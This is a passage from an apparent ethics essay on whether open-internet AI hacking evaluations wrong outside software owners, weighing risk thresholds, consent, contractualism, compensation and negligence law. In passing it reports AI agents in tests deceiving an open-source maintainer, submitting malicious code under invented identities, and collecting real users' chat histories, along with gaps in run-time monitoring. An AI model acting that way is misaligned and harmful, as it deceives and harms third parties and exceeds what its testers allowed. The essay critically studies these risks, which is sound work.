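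But this account doesn't tell us which risks are wrong. The man with the toaster also risks killing someone, and killing is wrong, so the account can't by itself distinguish using a toaster from playing low-chance Russian roulette. Its defenders can say that using the toaster is pro tanto wrong but that the benefit of making breakfast outweighs the wrong, which brings back the worry about devaluing rights. Or they can distinguish the two cases with a measure of risk such as Smith's.

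For outsiders, there is a further gap, because "killing is wrong" is about killing in general and doesn't establish that the shooter wronged this sleeper. We have to add that because killing wrongs the person killed, risking it wrongs the person who might have died, and that doesn't follow automatically. Suppose a man promises to return his neighbour's ladder by Sunday, then lends it to an unreliable friend, who happens to bring it back on Saturday. He risked breaking his promise, which would have wronged the neighbour. Some people would say that he wronged her anyway, and others that he was careless but didn't wrong her. The added step is more convincing when someone's life is at stake than when a ladder is, and a project's £200,000 is somewhere in between.

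### What each view implies for the thousand-run test

In the thousand-run test, each of the 100,000 projects has a 1 in 2 million chance of damage. The table compares this with two variations. In one, a single project has the same name as the target and attracts half of the agent's acts. In the other, the connection is open only if someone has made a mistake.

| | All projects equally exposed | One project shares the target's name | Connection open only by mistake |
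|---|---|---|---|
| Right against every risk | 100,000 infringements | 100,000 infringements, one far more serious | 100,000 infringements |
| Right against risks above 1 in 500,000 | None | One infringement | None |
| Right against harm that would be normal (Smith) | 100,000 infringements | 100,000 infringements | None, if the mistake would be abnormal enough |
| Domination | A complaint for every owner, if nobody outside can check the institute | The same | The same |
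| Wrongness of the act risked | Pro tanto wrong, if the risk is one that counts | The same, and worse for one project | The same as in the first column |

With a threshold of 1 in 500,000, the institute infringes nobody's right in the first version, although there is a 4.9% chance that it damages at least one project. Smith chose that threshold for a risk of death, and a sensible threshold for losing money would presumably be higher, so the result would be the same. The result also depends on whether one institute runs all the tests. If one institute runs the test five times, each project's risk rises to about 1 in 400,000, and the institute infringes 100,000 rights. If five institutes run it once each, none of them infringes any, although the owners face the same danger.

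McCarthy's view avoids this because even the smallest risk counts. Each of the 100,000 projects bears a burden of 10 pence, which makes £10,000 in total. If opening the connection prevents £3,000 of expected damage, the institute has violated 100,000 rights. If it prevents £30,000, the infringements may be permissible, though McCarthy thinks the good probably has to be much greater than the burden. This assumes that burdens add up across people. If we compared the benefit with one owner's 10 pence at a time, almost any test would be permissible. McCarthy adds the burdens up only provisionally and admits that nobody has a complete theory of how to do it.

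For Smith, the first version is roulette with a great many chambers. If the agent acts at all, it has to pick some project, and no special explanation is needed for why it picks any particular one. All 100,000 owners therefore have a complaint. The right of the owner whose project has the shared name is infringed no more than the others' rights, since the harm would be normal for all of them. But Smith treats probability as a second, equally legitimate measure of risk, so that owner can still say that the institute treated their project worse.

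The third version is the hardest for Smith. Each project's chance of damage is still 1 in 2 million, but the damage now requires a fault that happens in one test out of 100. If the institute checks its connections properly, such a fault needs a special explanation, and Smith's right may protect nobody. Over a thousand such tests, the institute should expect about ten open connections, 50 damaged projects and a bill of £10 million. Yet if we judge each test separately, it may infringe no one's right. Smith could answer that once the fault has happened a few times and the institute carries on with the same checks, the fault is no longer abnormal and needs no special explanation.

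## Whether outsiders have consented or would

A boxer who agrees to a match has no complaint about the risk of a broken nose. If the owners of all 100,000 software projects had agreed to the thousand-run test, it would be hard to say that the test wronged any of them, even those whose projects it damaged. Outsiders by definition have not agreed. Still, people often treat others who were never asked as having agreed, on the grounds that they stayed silent, that a government agreed on their behalf, or that they would have said yes.

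### What asking everyone would take

Consent is valid only if the person giving it understands what is proposed and is free to refuse. It covers only what the person agreed to, so a patient who agrees to have one tooth pulled has not consented to the removal of a second. Participants in medical research can also withdraw at any time without penalty.

Consent of this kind works as a veto. Steel (2026) points out in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* that researchers may never conduct a painful and disabling study that nobody would agree to, however valuable its results. If outsiders had the same right, no benefit could justify an open test without their agreement.

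No institute could get every outsider's agreement, because it doesn't know whom the agent will approach and would have to ask everyone it might approach. If each of 100,000 owners had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of refusing, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one refused, and the institute would also have to ask the people who use the software. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites Hansson's dilemma that giving everyone a veto would in effect ban any project that affects many people, but anything less doesn't deserve the name "informed consent" because people can't opt out.

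Steel argues that people have no general right to veto risks. Suppose driving to work slightly raises a pedestrian's risk of death, while staying at home slightly raises the chance that the floor collapses onto the neighbour downstairs. The driver has to do one or the other, so the pedestrian and the neighbour can't both have a veto.

This shows that vetoes are impossible when every option endangers somebody. But an institute can usually avoid endangering outsiders by running the test sealed. It could reply that an undetected dangerous ability also puts people at risk, but a sealed test can find such abilities too, if less often. Steel's more ordinary examples are better evidence. Nobody asks the people downstairs before moving into an empty flat, and hardly anyone thinks they should. So people can refuse some risks and not others, and we can't work out which from consent alone.

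### Silence and being online

In 1689 John Locke argued that people tacitly consent to a government merely by travelling on its roads. David Hume replied that we might as well say that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, though his only alternative is to jump into the sea. The owner of a small firm is in much the same position, since leaving the internet would mean closing the business.

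Silence sometimes counts as consent. If the chair of a meeting proposes finishing early and asks for objections, those who say nothing have agreed, because they know the chair is asking them and they could easily speak up. The firm's owner doesn't know there is anything to object to, so the owner's silence isn't consent.

Knowing about a risk is different from agreeing to it, so a tester can't show consent by pointing out that anyone who runs a server knows strangers will probe it. A shopkeeper who opens in a street with frequent burglaries hasn't consented to burglary, and the lock on the door suggests that the shopkeeper objects to it.

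Open-source developers invite strangers to propose changes to their code, and their licences usually disclaim any warranty. They have therefore consented to some of what testers do, and a maintainer who has to read a clumsy but honest proposal from a tester's agent has little to complain about. But the invitation doesn't extend to malicious code submitted under invented identities. According to AISI, GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service, so the maintainers had joined on terms that prohibited those actions. The disclaimers don't cover testers either, because they protect people who give away code from complaints by its users.

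Some companies invite attacks by publishing "bug bounty" rules, which state which systems outsiders may try to break into, what methods they may use, and what the company will pay for a flaw. This is valid consent to people the company has never met, so consent doesn't always require a personal request. But the consent is narrow, and the rules commonly forbid tricking staff. In AISI's most serious episode, the agent tried to trick a maintainer.

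### Permission from a community or a state

If individuals can't each have a veto, perhaps their community can decide for them. Some bioethicists want researchers to get a community's authorisation before releasing genetically modified animals nearby. Steel agrees that communities have a right to set the rules for such research, but thinks that in a democracy they already exercise that right by making laws, so a researcher who follows the law has the community's permission. On this view, Arizona had permitted the self-driving cars on behalf of the residents of Chandler, even though nobody asked the family of the boy one of them nearly hit.

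Steel also doubts that any smaller group has the authority to decide. A French trial tested whether an antibiotic could prevent sexually transmitted infections in gay men. The results mattered to gay men who weren't in the trial, which seems to give them a claim to be consulted. But the trial could also have increased antibiotic resistance, which would affect everyone in France who has sex, so they would all have a claim too. Similarly, a tester who got permission from an association of open-source maintainers would have left out the people who use their software.

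The argument from law works better for traffic than for AI tests. Legislatures have debated speed limits for over a century, but few have considered whether a tester may give a hacking agent an open internet connection, and their silence about a new activity is weak evidence that the public accepts it. Steel would probably still count compliance with the general law as permission. Häggström would not, since he wants the issue contested in elections with a well-informed electorate before companies build AI that might transform or end human society. That requirement seems right for a risk to everyone's life but excessive for a 1 in 2 million chance of damage to a software project.

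A bigger difficulty is that the internet crosses borders. Approval under British law can't stand in for the consent of a maintainer in Brazil. Steel compares people whose own state doesn't represent them to an unconscious patient with no relatives. Doctors treat such a patient at once if waiting would be dangerous, but they wait if the patient will wake in a few hours and the decision can be put off. Steel would therefore allow a study of reflective roof coatings that keep houses cool even where nobody can give permission for the community, because people would die during a delay and almost everyone wants to avoid heatstroke. Almost everyone wants secure software too, but many people might object to exposing strangers to a hacking agent when researchers could learn nearly as much from a sealed test, and waiting for better containment may do little harm.

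### What outsiders would have agreed to

Doctors also treat unconscious patients because the patients would presumably agree. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin warned against treating hypothetical agreement as a kind of agreement. If he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before learning its value, a buyer who made no offer then can't claim it at that price on Wednesday. If what people would have agreed to matters, it matters because it is evidence of whether the act was justified.

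T. M. Scanlon's contractualism builds on this idea. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People object to principles on their own behalf, so small complaints from many people don't add up to a large one. In Scanlon's example, a technician, Jones, is trapped in a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Contractualists say we should rescue him at once, because no single viewer has nearly as much to lose.

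Contractualists disagree about how to weigh a complaint about risk. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), considers each person's prospects before the outcome is known. Suppose a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Frick thinks we may choose the second because it is the better bet for every child, even though about 1,000 will die. Aaron James also defends this approach.

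Sophia Reibetanz argued in 1998 that if we know a principle will leave somebody badly harmed, that person's complaint counts in full even though we don't yet know who it will be. On this view, choosing the second vaccine kills 1,000 children to spare the others a limp. Scanlon took a similar position in his book but later gave it up.

On average, the programme of 100 open tests damages five projects and prevents £3 million of damage. If all projects are equally exposed, the two views' verdicts on the programme depend on who gets that protection.

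| Who is protected | Judged by prospects beforehand | Judged by eventual losses |
|---|---|---|
| The same 100,000 projects | Each owner bears £10 of risk and gets £30 of protection, so nobody can object | About five owners lose £200,000 so that the others save about £30 each, so the five can object |
| A million unconnected customers | Each owner bears £10 of risk so that each customer gains £3, so the owners can object | About five owners lose £200,000 so that each customer saves about £3, so the five can object |
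| 1,000 hospitals, about ten of which would each have lost £300,000 | Each owner bears £10 of risk so that each hospital gains £3,000, so the owners probably can't object | Five owners lose £200,000, but ten hospitals would have lost £300,000, so the five probably can't object |

The table counts only money. An owner could add that the tester's agent would cause the project's loss, whereas criminals would cause the hospital's, and many people think it matters who causes a loss.

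The second row is the strangest, because the tests prevent three times as much damage as they cause, yet fail on both views because the benefit is so thinly spread. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to add up small benefits after all. But contractualism explains, as the expected-outcome account could not, why the owner of the project that shares its name with the fictional target can reasonably object, even beforehand. In a single test, that project bears £5,000 of risk, and its owner gets 30 pence of the protection if it goes to all the projects equally. The objection is reasonable especially since the institute could rename its fictional company. The institute can't escape it by never looking up the name, provided we judge prospects by the evidence the institute should have had.

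Judging risks by eventual losses seems too strict for ordinary life, because planes occasionally crash onto houses and no passenger gains as much from a flight as the people in those houses lose. It is also awkward to apply to a single test, which has about a 95% chance of producing no victim. But it does explain why a victim might be owed something afterwards, however good the bet was.

Judging by prospects could justify forcing a few people, chosen by lottery, into lethal medical experiments if the policy would raise everyone's life expectancy. But after the lottery, somebody would still have to strap a particular person to the table. Frick answers that each stage of a policy must be justifiable to each person on the information available at that stage. So once an agent starts tampering with a particular project, and its owner faces a 1 in 20 chance of losing £200,000, anyone watching must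 stop the run, even if the test was a good bet for everyone when it began. An institute shouldn't be able to avoid this duty by not watching. AISI's security team caught the July activity through general monitoring, and AISI admits that it had no monitoring built to follow the evaluation as it ran.

None of this amounts to consent. If nobody could reasonably reject the test, the institute has a good answer for an owner who objects, but that owner still hasn't consented.

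### The Zika panel and the near-zero standard

Medical researchers face the same problem in human challenge trials, in which healthy volunteers agree to catch a disease so that researchers can study it or test a vaccine. The people whom the volunteers might infect have not agreed to that risk. In 2016 researchers proposed such a trial with Zika, a virus that is usually mild in adults but can severely damage a fetus. Two US government research institutes, one of them the army's, asked an independent panel whether the trial could be ethical.

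*Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials*, a panel report by Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2017), concluded that deliberately infecting volunteers with Zika could be ethical, but not yet. Among infected pregnant women in a US registry, 6% had babies with birth defects, and a Brazilian study found abnormalities in 42% of pregnancies. Nobody knew how long a volunteer could pass on the virus. Researchers had found it in semen 93 days after infection, but most challenge trials confine volunteers for no more than ten days. The panel reasoned that third parties generally can't know about such risks, protect themselves or consent, so the risks are "only reasonable if they can be reduced to near-zero". Trials with malaria and dengue could meet this standard by isolating volunteers until they tested negative.

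The standard works as a substitute for consent. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* notes that some writers want researchers to ask third parties for consent, and describes strict isolation as a way to make asking unnecessary.

The panel didn't say how close to zero the risk had to be. Durbin, a researcher who favoured the trial, replied in IRB Advisor's *Researcher* that more than 40,000 cases in travellers had led to only about 40 sexual transmissions. Someone could accept that figure and still think a risk of one in a thousand too high when the victim might be a fetus. The panel had objected largely because of what was unknown, and researchers later learned more. By 2019, when Palacios and Shah published *When could human challenge trials be deployed to combat emerging infectious diseases?*, researchers thought that people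 could transmit the virus for about 30 days, and ordinary vaccine trials were struggling to find enough cases. Palacios and Shah, both former panel members, thought a challenge trial might now have considerable value if it had independent review and a plan to protect bystanders.

By this reasoning, AISI's July evaluation was also premature. Its testers did not know what the newest models would do with an open connection, and could have learned more by using a simulated internet first. The thousand-run test is harder to judge. Each project's risk of 1 in 2 million is surely near zero, but the panel also asked researchers to show that the risks to third parties were unlikely to come about, which suggests considering all third parties together. The chance that the agent acts on somebody is 63% and the chance that it damages something is 4.9%, and neither is near zero.

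### Whether bystanders are owed what participants are owed

Holly Fernandez Lynch sat on the Zika panel but later made a case for a looser standard in *Minimal or reasonable?* (2020). Fernandez Lynch contrasts two US standards. When researchers study people who can't consent, the rules typically allow only "minimal" risk, roughly the risks of daily life. Outside research, negligence law lets people impose "reasonable" risks on one another. Fernandez Lynch suggests that participants and bystanders who haven't consented may deserve equal protection, but also that risks from research may not be special. If so, "reasonable" may be the best standard for both groups.

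Fernandez Lynch calls this a preliminary case and leaves open how much the two standards would differ in practice. They could differ a good deal for AI tests, because whether a risk is reasonable depends on what taking it achieves and how easily one could avoid it, while whether it is minimal doesn't depend on the benefit. Opening the connection, for example, might be reasonable if it prevents £30,000 of damage but unreasonable if it prevents £3,000.

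Others think bystanders deserve more protection than participants. Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, note that research regulations set no limit on the risks that consenting adults may take. Hausman (2007), in *Third-Party Risks in Research*, argues that people who lack the protection of consent, and who usually get nothing in return, need stricter protections of other kinds. The Belmont Report, a founding document of American research ethics, by contrast gives special weight to risks to participants. *Regulating impact on bystanders in clinical trials*, a survey of guidelines and scholarship, found positions ranging from almost no consideration of bystanders to more protection for them than for participants.

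Part of this disagreement may come from treating two complaints as one. Participants can complain that researchers put them in danger, and also that researchers use them to get results. Consent is especially important for the second complaint, which would explain why researchers need it even for a harmless questionnaire. Bystanders who are only put in danger have just the first complaint, but it seems as strong as a participant's when the danger is the same. Most outsiders to AI tests are in this position. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 deceived is an exception, because the agent was trying to use the maintainer to complete its task, even though AISI never meant it to.

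### Who should review the risk

In the United States, institutional review boards approve research on people, but their rules barely cover anyone else. Seema Shah, who chaired the Zika panel, said in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability* that "no one is on the hook" for bystanders. In *Contentious risks demand a new approach* (2018), Shah, Kimmelman and their fellow panel members proposed a new kind of review. Funding agencies would look out for proposals that put bystanders at substantial risk and leave them unable to protect themselves. A small group drawn from a national pool of experts would then judge each proposal and publish its opinion. This could work for a public institute, but a company that pays for its own tests has no outside funder to stop it.

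In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, recommends that existing research review boards identify and try to minimise risks to people outside a study, particularly those who don't know about the risk and can't protect themselves. The boards would consider how likely, serious and foreseeable a harm is, and how directly it follows from the research. They would ignore risks no greater than those of daily life.

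That last threshold needs care online, because what criminals do to a firm is a poor guide to what researchers may do to it. Criminals try stolen passwords on ordinary servers all the time, so a tester could say that a few hundred more attempts are part of daily life. The Zika panel considered a similar argument for holding the trial where the virus was already spreading. Volunteers there might have caught Zika anyway, so the trial would add less to their risk. But a tester's attack doesn't replace a criminal's, so the firm faces both.

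Hausman thinks review boards are the wrong bodies to address risks to outsiders. A board in Wisconsin once had to consider transplanting a monkey's liver into a dying patient, which might have introduced a new disease into humans. It looked only at the risk to the patient, after getting assurances that others knew about the wider danger. Hausman defends this because boards cannot coordinate their decisions or make policy, and they see only research on human subjects, although research on plants or nanotechnology can endanger outsiders too. AI evaluations can fall into the same gap, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* describes human subjects research as research that studies humans, and a cyber evaluation studies software.

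### Whether the people agents contact are research subjects

A test that was supposed to involve only software can end up involving people. Under the US definition that SACHRP quotes, a living person is a human subject if a researcher either obtains information about them through "intervention or interaction" and then uses or analyses it, or obtains or analyses private information that identifies them. These rules don't bind a British institute or most company research, but they are a useful guide.

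The maintainer in AISI's evaluation comes close to meeting the first part. The agent looked into the project's maintainers and corresponded with one of them, and AISI analysed the records. Whether an agent's message counts as contact with a researcher is debatable, though it would be odd if researchers could avoid the rules by having software send their messages. The stronger reason to think the maintainer doesn't meet the first part is that AISI was collecting information about the model, and the maintainer's replies mattered only as part of what the model had to deal with.

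OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), from the US office that oversees research on people, describes some similar cases. A professor wrote to 200 leading restaurants, falsely claiming that a diner had got food poisoning, to see how managers would respond. Some students planned to pose as customers to find out whether pharmacists discriminated by race and appearance. The speaker who presented these cases treated the restaurant staff and pharmacists as third parties, but their reactions were what the researchers wanted to study. An AI test that measured how often an agent could talk maintainers into accepting bad code would also be studying the maintainers' reactions, so it would be hard to deny that they were its subjects.

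The second part of the definition may apply even to people no one interacted with. In the Irregular incidents, Opus 4.7 collected the chat histories of a real application's users, and Anthropic then studied the run. SACHRP says that collecting information only to find out what risk someone faced doesn't make that person a subject. Studying the run to learn about the model is a different purpose, although the users' messages were incidental to it.

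Not too much should depend on whether the maintainer counts as a subject. If so, AISI needed consent or a formal waiver, and if not, the rules required almost nothing, although the deception was the same. The users of the software, who had more to lose than the maintainer, are not subjects however the term is read.

### A public institute or a company

AISI is part of the British government, so its ministers answer to Parliament for what it does, and voters can replace those ministers. This gives a British firm some say, however remote, over AISI's tests that it doesn't have over a company's tests. That is a reason to trust AISI more than a company, but it doesn't mean that AISI may consent on anyone's behalf.

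On Steel's argument, a public institute has no special authority, since a company can obey the law just as well. Hausman is more demanding and holds that policies on third-party risk are legitimate only if representative institutions make them, because those at risk should have some say. Government ownership alone doesn't make a testing institute representative. AISI had treated open internet access as standard in its cyber tests, and says it will now require an active justification each time. In its October account of its changes, AISI says it worked on its decisions about risk with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, another government body that doesn't represent the people exposed either.

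If Parliament set rules for open tests, AISI and any company that followed those rules would have a much better claim to be acting with the British public's permission, but neither would have permission from the maintainer in Brazil.

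## Whether compensation makes the risk acceptable

An institute that can't ask outsiders for permission can still offer them compensation. It could pay for harm, by giving £200,000 to the owner of any project its agent damages. It could pay for exposure, by giving every owner something whether or not the agent does any damage. Or it could count the test's findings as a benefit in kind, if they make the owners' projects safer. The table gives the amounts for the thousand-run test, assuming the open connection prevents £30,000 of damage and all 100,000 projects share the protection equally.

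| | Who receives it | Amount each | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for harm | Owners of damaged projects | £200,000 | £10,000 |
| Payment for exposure | All owners | 10 pence | £10,000 |
| Benefit in kind | All owners | 30 pence of protection | £30,000 |

A reliable promise of compensation, made before the test, helps even the owners whose projects escape damage, though there is about a 95% chance that nobody will receive a payment. Each owner still has a 1 in 2 million chance of losing £200,000, but would get the money back. Owners may still object that nobody asked them, or that money can't undo some kinds of damage, such as a leak of users' private messages.

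### Why paying is not always enough

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick describes a person's rights as a boundary and asks whether others may cross it without permission if they compensate that person. He defines full compensation as enough to leave the victim no worse off than if nobody had crossed the boundary. He assumes that victims take reasonable steps to limit their losses, so a maintainer who noticed the damage and ignored it for a month couldn't claim compensation for the whole month.

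Full compensation is usually a bad price for the person who receives it, which is one reason not to allow every crossing that someone pays for. Suppose a film company would pay up to £5,000 to use a farmer's barn, and the farmer would accept anything from £1,000. If they negotiate, they will probably settle somewhere in between. If the company may use the barn first and pay £1,000 afterwards, it keeps the entire gain. Nozick calls the price they would have negotiated "market compensation" and thinks the best way to discover it is to let them negotiate. In the thousand-run test, 10 pence leaves each owner no better or worse off than before. If the institute itself gained the £30,000 and gave the owners half the surplus, each would get 20 pence in total.

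Another reason is fear. Nozick imagines someone who hears that an acquaintance broke an arm in a fall and collected $2,000, and thinks the acquaintance was lucky. The same person would spend an anxious month if a stranger threatened to break his arm and promised him $2,000 afterwards. A system that allowed such assaults would also frighten people who never became victims, and nobody would compensate them. By contrast, few people would worry much that somebody might take their car for a while and pay for all the inconvenience.

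Damage to a software project is usually more like the loss of the car, but a leak of private messages is more like the broken arm, since people may fear humiliation even if they know they will be compensated. Keeping outsiders from finding out might not remove this fear. Nozick considers a scheme in which attackers compensate their victims at once and bribe them to keep quiet. People would still know that the system allowed attacks, and they could no longer work out their own chances of suffering one. Private settlements between testers and hacked firms would have the same drawback.

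Nozick would consider allowing some acts without prior permission, with compensation for the victims, when nobody can tell in advance who the victims will be or finding out would be more trouble than the act is worth. People must not fear such acts, and the benefits must be great, though he admits that he has no precise principle for deciding which benefits are great enough. In an open test, the institute can't tell in advance who the victim will be, because it can't know which project its agent will pick. Whether the benefits are great enough depends on how much the institute would learn from a sealed test.

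### Whether a ban also calls for compensation

If a government banned open tests, the testers might argue that they deserve compensation themselves. Nozick takes this argument seriously because a ban on a risky activity stops some people who would never have hurt anyone. A person with epilepsy, for example, might drive for a lifetime without an accident. Forbidding that person to drive makes others safer, but the person then has to pay for taxis in a society built around cars. Nozick therefore proposes that people who ban an activity because it *might* cause harm must compensate those disadvantaged by the ban.

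Nozick doesn't think that people who stop someone from playing Russian roulette owe that person compensation. He also doesn't think a factory's neighbours owe its owner anything for banning a dangerous process, if the owner has other profitable ones. In his sense, a ban disadvantages people only if it leaves them badly off compared with the normal situation, and losing their most profitable option isn't enough to do that.

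By this standard, large AI companies would have no claim to compensation for a ban on open tests, since they could still run sealed tests. A small evaluator might have a better claim if it couldn't afford a convincing simulation of the internet and had no other way to stay in business. Nozick suggests that people who lose their only means of earning a living should perhaps be compensated, even if their work is unusual. A government could compensate the evaluator by letting it use a publicly funded simulation.

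Nozick used this principle in trying to show that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that this attempt fails at every step. Even if Warren is right, the arguments about unfair prices and fear could still be sound, because neither depends on how states arise.

### What 10 pence shows

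Nozick considers two forms of compensation for risky acts, paying only the people who are harmed and paying everyone put at risk. He thinks paying everyone would be fairer than letting people impose normal risks on one another, but that calculating and delivering the payments would be enormously expensive. In the thousand-run test, if it cost £1 to send each owner 10 pence, the institute would spend £100,000 to hand out £10,000, and it would do better to spend the money on containment.

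The owners could also pool their payments to compensate whoever suffers the damage. Over 100 tests, the pool would collect £1 million, enough to cover the five projects expected to be damaged. But after a single test it would hold only £10,000, with a 4.9% chance of owing £200,000 or more, so the owners would need an insurer to cover the shortfall. If full compensation were reliably guaranteed, they would have no expected financial loss, and giving each of them an extra 10 pence would pay them twice for the same risk.

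Paying everyone makes more sense when the possible harm is death, because nobody can compensate the victim afterwards. Even then, the expected loss is a poor guide to what would make the risk acceptable. In the version of Russian roulette with a 1 in 600,000 chance of killing the sleeper, the expected loss is £3.33 if we value a life at £2 million. A shooter who leaves the sleeper £3.33 has still wronged them, because they might not have agreed to the game at any price.

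The 10 pence therefore measures how little money each owner can expect to lose, which matters when deciding how much effort to put into paying them. It doesn't settle whether the institute wronged them. Taking 10 pence from a stranger's coat is still theft, but a small expected loss doesn't show that anyone was wronged. A man who makes toast also imposes a tiny expected loss on his neighbours, and nobody thinks he should pay them.

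The figure is also an average. If one project shared the fictional target's name, its owner's exposure would be worth £5,000. A flat payment of 10 pence would give that owner almost nothing and overpay nearly everyone else.

### A fair exchange of risks

Nobody pays a cyclist for the risk from delivery vans, but the cyclist gets parcels too and may drive a van on other days. Sven Ove Hansson, who posed the dilemma about giving everyone a veto, thinks arrangements like this can make a risk acceptable. He thinks people have a right that others not expose them to risk, but that other considerations can override this right, in particular when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed.

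Hansson's condition is stricter than the expected-outcome account, which allows a large benefit to some people to outweigh a risk to others. It resembles a proposal by the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who thought that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death in pursuit of their own ends. Nozick objects that such a system is unfair to some of those it exposes, because a child whom a driver kills never received a comparable benefit. Hansson's condition faces the same objection, because a system that is expected to leave a child better off may still give that child nothing.

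Road users put each other at risk, but software maintainers don't put testing institutes at similar risk. The maintainers might still gain if the tests lead to fewer attacks by criminals. If the open connection prevents £30,000 of damage to the same projects, each owner gets 30 pence of protection for 10 pence of risk, which looks like a fair exchange. If it prevents only £3,000, each gets 3 pence of protection for the same risk. Neither amount is nearly enough to make the exchange fair for the project with the shared name.

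Maintainers also benefit from safer AI in a more general way. One might someday need treatment at a hospital that a test helped to protect. But maintainers would get much of the benefit of safer AI even without the open connection, and that part can't count as compensation for the risk.

It also matters who created the danger. Nozick distinguishes a bodyguard, who makes clients safer, from a protection racket, whose victims would be just as safe if the racketeers had never existed. A company that builds a model capable of hacking and then tests it makes outsiders safer than if it had released the model untested. But the company created part of the danger that the testing reduces, so it can't fairly count all of this benefit as compensation for the risk its tests impose on outsiders. A public institute that tests other people's models has a better claim to be compensating them, because those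 models would exist without the institute.

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes identifying who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides on it, then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. If an institute tells maintainers about flaws in their software, or reviews their code for free, people who were only exposed to the risk now also benefit. They still have no say in the decision, so these benefits don't answer the complaint that the institute has unchecked power over them.

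### Negligence without harm

Most courts would give little weight to moral arguments for payment if nobody suffered harm. To win a negligence case in the United States, a claimant normally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the claimant harm. English law is similar. Adar and Perry want to drop the harm requirement so that people could sue over any foreseeable and unreasonable risk negligently imposed on them.

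Their main example is Michael Buckley, a pipe fitter whose railway employer negligently exposed him to asbestos for three years. Buckley had no symptoms, but he sued over his fear of cancer and the cost of medical checks. The US Supreme Court ruled against him in 1997. He could have recovered compensation if he had developed cancer, but without symptoms he couldn't even have used negligence law to make the railway stop exposing him.

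Adar and Perry argue that the law contradicts itself. A careless employer immediately breaches a duty to a worker, so the worker has already suffered a legal wrong, yet the law offers no remedy until an injury appears. A legal system might recognise a wrong and still decide that it isn't worth a court's time, so this isn't a clear contradiction. But they are right that harm isn't essential to a lawsuit, since people can sue over trespass, libel or a broken contract without proving any loss. It is odd that a landowner can sue a stranger for walking across the lawn, but not for carelessly endangering the landowner's life if no injury follows.

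The legal theorist Ernest Weinrib defends the harm requirement by arguing that an injury singles out one claimant from everyone else who faced the same risk. Adar and Perry reply that the duty of care already does this by connecting the careless person to the people who were owed that duty. Their reply works well for an employer and a worker, but less well for an open AI test, where the tester might owe the same duty to everyone with a server.

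The proposal also covers only unreasonable risks. Under one common standard, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, people are negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden is less than the expected harm it prevents. In the thousand-run test, the precaution is to seal the connection, and the burden is the benefit the institute would give up by doing so.

| Benefit of the open connection | Expected loss to outsiders | Is leaving it open negligent? | Claim for exposure alone, under the proposal |
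|---|---|---|---|
| £3,000 | £10,000 | Yes | Yes, for all 100,000 owners |
| £30,000 | £10,000 | No | No |

In the second case, the institute took a reasonable risk, so an owner whose project suffers £200,000 of damage probably has no claim in negligence either, with or without the harm requirement. A duty to compensate that owner would need a different basis, such as a promise made before the test or a rule that testers pay for all the damage they cause.

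In *Ways to Reform the Law*, Bnefsi (2023) proposes a narrower change, a new tort called "infliction of precarity" for conduct that puts people at persistent and heightened risk. US courts don't treat risk itself as an injury, but Bnefsi considers this kind of risk a real harm because it reduces people's ability to keep their lives secure. Most owners in the thousand-run test wouldn't qualify, since their risk is tiny and ends with the test, but an owner whose project shared the target's name in repeated tests might.

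### Objections to suing over a risk

If anyone exposed to an unreasonable risk can sue, there will be far more possible claimants than victims. If the institute repeated the thousand-run test, it would damage about one project every 20 tests, and those 20 tests would expose about two million owners. Adar and Perry reply that most of these owners would never know they had been exposed, and that people who have lost nothing rarely want to go to the trouble of suing. If many did sue, a court could combine their claims. The reply depends partly on outsiders knowing so little, so it would be weaker if testers told everyone they had exposed.

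Damages are also hard to calculate because the outsiders have suffered no loss. A court could award damages equal to the expected harm, but estimates of that harm can differ enormously even among people who have studied the same tests. Adar and Perry share this worry about risk-based damages and mostly prefer other remedies. A court could order a tester to close an open connection, and a single claimant could win that order on behalf of everyone at risk. If the test is over, the court could take away whatever the tester saved by skipping a precaution. For instance, if an institute knowingly went without a £50,000 simulation to save money, the court could use the simulation's price without estimating anybody's risk.

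The most serious objection is that liability might deter useful tests. Suppose opening the connection would prevent £15,000 of damage but cause an expected loss of £10,000. The institute should open it. If courts always recognised this as reasonable, the institute would owe nothing, so liability would not deter it. But courts make mistakes, especially when they know that something went wrong. Suppose the institute expects a court to find it negligent, and values the public's £15,000 as its own. It would still open the connection if it had to pay only for actual damage. If it also had to pay for exposure, its expected bill would double to about £20,000, and it would seal the connection.

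Adar and Perry acknowledge this danger but think nobody knows how common such mistakes are. They suggest letting each person sue for either the exposure or the later harm, but not both, or making court orders the usual remedy. A tester ordered to take a worthwhile precaution would pay only for that precaution. Relying on court orders seems the best of their replies, although a court would have to act quickly, since AISI's July evaluation lasted only three days.

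### Insurance, a fund and nominal damages

Nozick asks whether people may take risks if they couldn't afford to compensate a victim. A ban would punish some people who would never have hurt anyone, but without one, some victims would go uncompensated. Compulsory insurance is a sensible compromise, as it is for drivers. A tester would have to show before the first run that somebody could pay a victim £200,000, and an insurer would have good reason to check the tester's network before selling the policy.

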